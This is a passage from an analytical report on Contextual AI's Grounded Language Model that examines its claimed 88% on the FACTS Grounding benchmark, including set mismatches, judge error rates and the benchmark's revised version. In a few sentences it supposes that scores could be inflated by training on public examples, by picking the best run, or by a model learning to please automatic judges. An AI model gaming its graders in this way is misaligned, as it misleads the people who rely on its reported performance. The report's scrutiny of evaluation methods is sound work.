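Contextual AI did publish a figure for its document parser. In a test on companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, adding information about each passage's place in its document raised the "equivalence score", which measures how well the system's answers match reference answers, from 69.2% to 84.0%. The gain came from preparing the documents differently, and the company mentions no further training of the retriever or the generator. This is the company's own result on one kind of document, but it suggests that a customer can gain a lot without joint training.

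From August 2025, customers could also choose OpenAI's GPT-5 as their generator. By January 2026, the platform also supported models from Anthropic and Google. Contextual AI's *2026 Release Updates* (2026) describes a new tool, Agent Composer, for "assembling pre-made components" into custom workflows. Contextual AI could still tune its search components to suit an outside model, but it could not train that model together with the retriever, which was the approach it had proposed in 2024.

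Kiela's emphasis had also changed. "The model is almost commoditized at this point," he told VentureBeat that month, arguing that the hard part was getting a company's documents and institutional knowledge to the model. He still made a case for the GLM in the same interview, blaming the hallucinations of early RAG systems partly on generators that nobody had trained to stay grounded. Customers told the company of large savings, and one manufacturer said it had cut an eight-hour analysis of faults to 20 minutes. Kiela acknowledged that these figures came from the customers themselves. Because customers could choose among several generators, the savings are not evidence for the GLM in particular.

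### The Google DeepMind deal

Kiela's time at the company ended with Google DeepMind's hiring and licensing deal in May 2026. Both reported prices, roughly $100 million and $80–90 million, came from anonymous sources, several in Bloomberg's report and one in Babu and Cai's Reuters report. Google declined to comment, and Contextual AI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Google had made similar arrangements with the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 and the coding company Windsurf in 2025, paying $2.4 billion in the Windsurf deal. Such deals avoid the US antitrust review that an acquisition would require, because the buyer does not take control of the other company. The price reported for Contextual AI is close to the $100 million it had raised in its two announced funding rounds. The reports do not identify the licensed technology, and Google may have cared more about the researchers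 than about any product, so the deal is not evidence that the GLM or joint training worked as claimed.

Contextual AI continued as a separate company. According to *Forget RAG Pipelines*, a page in the directory of the conference organizer AI Engineer, the remaining product team was to work under an interim chief executive, Jay Chen. Neo4j's *Emil Eifrem at HumanX 2026* (2026), a listing for another conference, gives Chen the same title. The company does not appear to have announced a successor to the GLM or a date for withdrawing it. In its undated documentation, it offers the model to developers and advertises "top performance on FACTS".

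## What the 88% score on FACTS measures

Contextual AI's main public evidence for the GLM was its score on FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google released in December 2024. According to company figures reported by VentureBeat, the GLM scored 88%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (84.6%), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (79.4%) and OpenAI's GPT-4o (78.8%). A higher score means that more of a model's answers kept to the documents it was given. But the scores also depend on which examples each model was tested on, and on how well the models that judge the answers detect unsupported claims.

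### From document to score

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,719 examples written by people hired for the purpose. Each example has a document from the web, an instruction to answer only from that document, and a request. In one, the document explains how US courts have interpreted a budget rule on medical marijuana, and the request is "What did the first circuit conclude?" The documents cover medicine, law, technology, finance and retail. They average 2,500 tokens and can be as long as 32,000.

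Three judge models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) assess each answer in two steps. They first check whether it addresses the request. If someone asks why a company's revenue fell, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to the document but doesn't explain the fall. The benchmark disqualifies an answer only if all three judges find it inadequate.

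Each judge then checks whether the document supports every claim in the answer, and fails the whole answer if even one is unsupported. The instructions for two of the judges give the example of a document that says only that apples are red and bananas are yellow. "Apples are red" is supported, "Bananas are green" contradicts the document, and "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, however plausible. "Enjoy your fruit!" doesn't need support.

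Each judge's score for a model is the percentage of the model's answers that the judge approved, with disqualified answers counted as failures. The final score is the average of the three judges' percentages, so an answer that only two judges approve earns two-thirds of a point.

Because one unsupported claim is enough to fail an answer, long answers are more likely to fail than short ones. If each claim has a 98.7% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has about an 88% chance (0.987^10) of being fully grounded, and an answer with 20 claims has about a 77% chance. The GLM's avoid_commentary setting could therefore affect the score, since it removes remarks that might contain an unsupported claim. Contextual AI did not say whether it turned the setting on for this test.

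### What the benchmark leaves out

Every request in FACTS Grounding includes the document needed to answer it, so the benchmark does not test retrieval. The score is evidence about the GLM as a generator, but not about whether training it together with a retriever would help.

For the same reason, the benchmark does not test what a model does with irrelevant documents. Contextual AI's definition of groundedness requires a model to refuse in that case, and Kiela told VentureBeat that the ability to say "I don't know" was "a very powerful feature" for businesses. The writers had to make every request in FACTS Grounding answerable from its document, so a refusal would always be a mistake, and the benchmark cannot show whether the GLM has this ability.

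Jacovi and colleagues also told the writers to avoid requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics, logical reasoning or creativity, and they removed documents with badly scanned text. These exclusions make sense for a test meant to separate grounding from other skills, but they make it easier than much of the work Contextual AI was selling to banks and chip designers, where an answer may depend on reading a circuit diagram or reconciling several technical documents. The company's private tests on customer data were supposed to cover such cases.

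### Public and private examples

Google published 860 of the examples, the public set, and withheld the other 859 so that developers could not train on them. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), scores on the official leaderboard on Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, are averages over both sets. Contextual AI claimed the top result only on the public set.

The text of Contextual AI's announcement gives no scores for the other models and no source for them. But the 79.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 78.8% for GPT-4o match the averages over both sets in Jacovi and colleagues' paper. The 84.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash matches the figure in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a Google technical report that took its FACTS scores from Kaggle. Three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so Contextual AI seems to have compared its own score on 860 examples with its competitors' scores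 on all 1,719.

The paper also lists each judge's scores on the public set, which allows a fairer comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 87.3%, 71.7% and 86.7%, an average of 81.9%. GPT-4o scored 85.3%, 70.7% and 78.5%, an average of 78.2%. On this basis, the GLM leads Claude by 6.1 points instead of 8.6, and GPT-4o by 9.8 points instead of 9.2. No public-set score for the final version of Gemini 2.0 Flash appears to be available. An experimental version averaged 82.9% on the public set and 83.6% overall, so the GLM's lead over Gemini may be slightly larger than the reported 3.4 points.

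These leads are too large to be mere chance. Jacovi and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of about ±1.9 points for Claude and GPT-4o over both sets. Contextual AI published no interval for the GLM, but the usual formula for a percentage gives

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 860) ≈ 0.022

or about ±2.2 points. By the same method, the interval for the lead over Claude on the public set runs from roughly 3 to 9 points. The lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash is less certain, at roughly 1 to 6 points if the difference between the sets is ignored.

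That difference can be several points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 81.9% on the public set but 76.9% on the private one, and Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 77.5% and 70.9%. Google tested both models before releasing the public set, so leaked examples cannot explain the gap. GPT-4o did slightly better on the private set. So a public score of 88% could correspond to an overall score a few points higher or lower, even if Contextual AI never used the public examples to develop the GLM.

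Developers can also raise a model's score on a public test set without improving the model much, by training on the examples or by testing many versions and reporting the best. There is no evidence that Contextual AI did either, but only a score on the private set could largely rule it out. In *Dynabench* (2021), Kiela and his colleagues argued that models can excel on fixed test sets and still fail on simple new examples, and proposed that people keep writing new questions to fool the latest models. Four years later, his company based its most prominent claim on 860 fixed examples, although its customer datasets, which were built around models' failures, were closer to what he had recommended.

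### How often the judges are wrong

Jacovi and colleagues checked the judges against people's verdicts on about 400 answers. They tried seven versions of the instructions and kept the best one for each judge. With those instructions, the judges made these errors:

| Judge | Grounded answers rejected | Ungrounded answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 45% |
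| GPT-4o | 17% | 32% |

The judges agreed with people on 81% to 87% of the answers. About 85% of the answers were grounded, so a judge that marked every answer as grounded would have done about as well.

A model's score is therefore different from the share of its answers that are grounded. If g is the true share, and the judges make errors at the average rates in the table, the expected score before any disqualifications is

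s = 0.888g + 0.446(1 − g)

The first term covers grounded answers, of which the judges approve 88.8% on average, and the second covers ungrounded answers, of which they approve 44.6%. A model that never made an unsupported claim would score about 89%, and a model that made one in every answer would still score about 45%. On this estimate, the GLM's 88% is close to the highest score the judges would normally give, so it does not mean that 12% of its answers contained hallucinations.

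The formula also implies that judging errors shrink the differences between models. A model with 90% of its answers grounded would score about 84%, four or five points below a model whose answers were all grounded. The GLM's real advantage over Claude could therefore be larger than 6.1 points. These estimates are rough because the error rates for ungrounded answers come from about 60 cases and may vary between models.

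Jacovi and colleagues also found that judges tended to rate their own answers higher, by 3.23% on average. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a model among the three judges, while the GLM was built on Meta's Llama, so this bias would have put it at a slight disadvantage. On the other hand, the GLM's reinforcement learning drew on Contextual AI's work on reward models, so some of its score could come from having learned to produce answers that automatic judges rate highly.

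The check for inadequate answers is the weakest part of the grading. Jacovi and colleagues tested it on 450 answers. The paper reports two error rates without saying which is which, but they fit the small number of disqualifications only if each judge missed between 63% and 81% of the inadequate answers. All three judges must agree to disqualify an answer, so at least 81% of the inadequate answers would have escaped disqualification. Across the nine models in the paper, disqualifications lowered the final scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points.

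A model could therefore score well by giving safe, thin answers. The GLM may not have done this, but Contextual AI did not publish the model's answers or say how many were disqualified.

### Gemini catches up

The GLM's clear lead over general-purpose models lasted about three months at most. Google DeepMind reported 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated June 5, 2025, and *Gemini 2.5* reported the same score for the model in July. The GLM's 88% is 0.2 points higher, which is far less than the margin of error. Google's score covers the private set too.

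Other models were well behind. In the same report, DeepSeek R1 scored 82.4%, Claude 4 Opus 77.7% and OpenAI's o3 69.9%. o3 scored lower than GPT-4o, which had scored 78.8%, even though o3 was much better at mathematics and coding. This supports Contextual AI's argument that models don't automatically become more grounded as they become more capable. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's score shows that a company can reach the GLM's level without building a model only for groundedness.

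Google designed the benchmark, supplied one of the judges and built the model that led the published tables. In *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an article about a later version, Hacks/Hackers, an organization for journalists and technologists, warned newsrooms to consider who was doing the measuring. In the original results, the experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash also leads without the Gemini judge's verdicts, averaging 81.4% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 76.8% and GPT-4o's 75.2%. Google's choice of tasks could still have given its model an advantage.

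### Version 2

On December 9, 2025, Google released a second version of FACTS Grounding. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, explain that they kept all the examples but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly changed the judges' instructions. Scores fell sharply:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8% | 74.2% |
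| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3% | 69.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.1% | 56.1% |
| o3 | 69.9% | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 62.1% | 29.3% |

Cheng and colleagues compared the old and new judges on 320 answers that people had also assessed. Their figures imply that the old judges, with their original instructions, approved between 71% and 85% of the ungrounded answers, a much worse result than in the 2024 check. Of the new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 51% and GPT-5 approved 32%. They also rejected more of the grounded answers than the old judges did, 17% and 27% respectively. If the rejection rates for grounded answers held generally, a perfectly grounded model would score about 89% with the old judges and 78% with the new ones.

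Much of the fall in scores from version 1 to version 2 therefore comes from the change in grading, and 74.2% may again be close to the practical maximum. The fall ranges from 14 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 34 for o3, so there is no reliable way to convert the GLM's 88% into a version 2 score. The five models in the table kept their order, which is some evidence that version 1 measured a real difference between them.

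Newer models did not always score higher. Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best grounding score, ahead of GPT-5 at 69.6% and the newer Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. By March 25, 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to the leaderboard newsletter The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). No one appears to have reported later standings, and newer models may have overtaken it.

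### Outside tests and press reports

Cheng and colleagues chose 15 well-known models from four large developers for their table, so the GLM's absence is not evidence that it did badly. No one outside Contextual AI appears to have published a test of the GLM on either version of FACTS Grounding or any other benchmark, and no private-set score for it seems to exist.

Google DeepMind invited developers to submit models for evaluation when the benchmark came out, so Contextual AI could have submitted its model. For the 2025 version, Kaggle holds the private examples and runs the tests, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025).

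Press coverage of the 88% score added no independent evidence. VentureBeat attributed the four scores to the company, interviewed Kiela and reproduced the company's chart, but reported no test of its own. Google Cloud's customer case study, *Contextual AI*, credits the company with "the highest performance" on FACTS. Readers could easily mistake this for an official result because Google Cloud staff helped create the benchmark, but the case study gives no score from the private set.

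An independent test on the public set would not be difficult. Google has published the examples and the judges' instructions, and Contextual AI sells access to the GLM. The 860 documents average 2,500 tokens each, for a total of roughly 2.2 million, about twice the free input allowance that Contextual AI offered new users in 2025.
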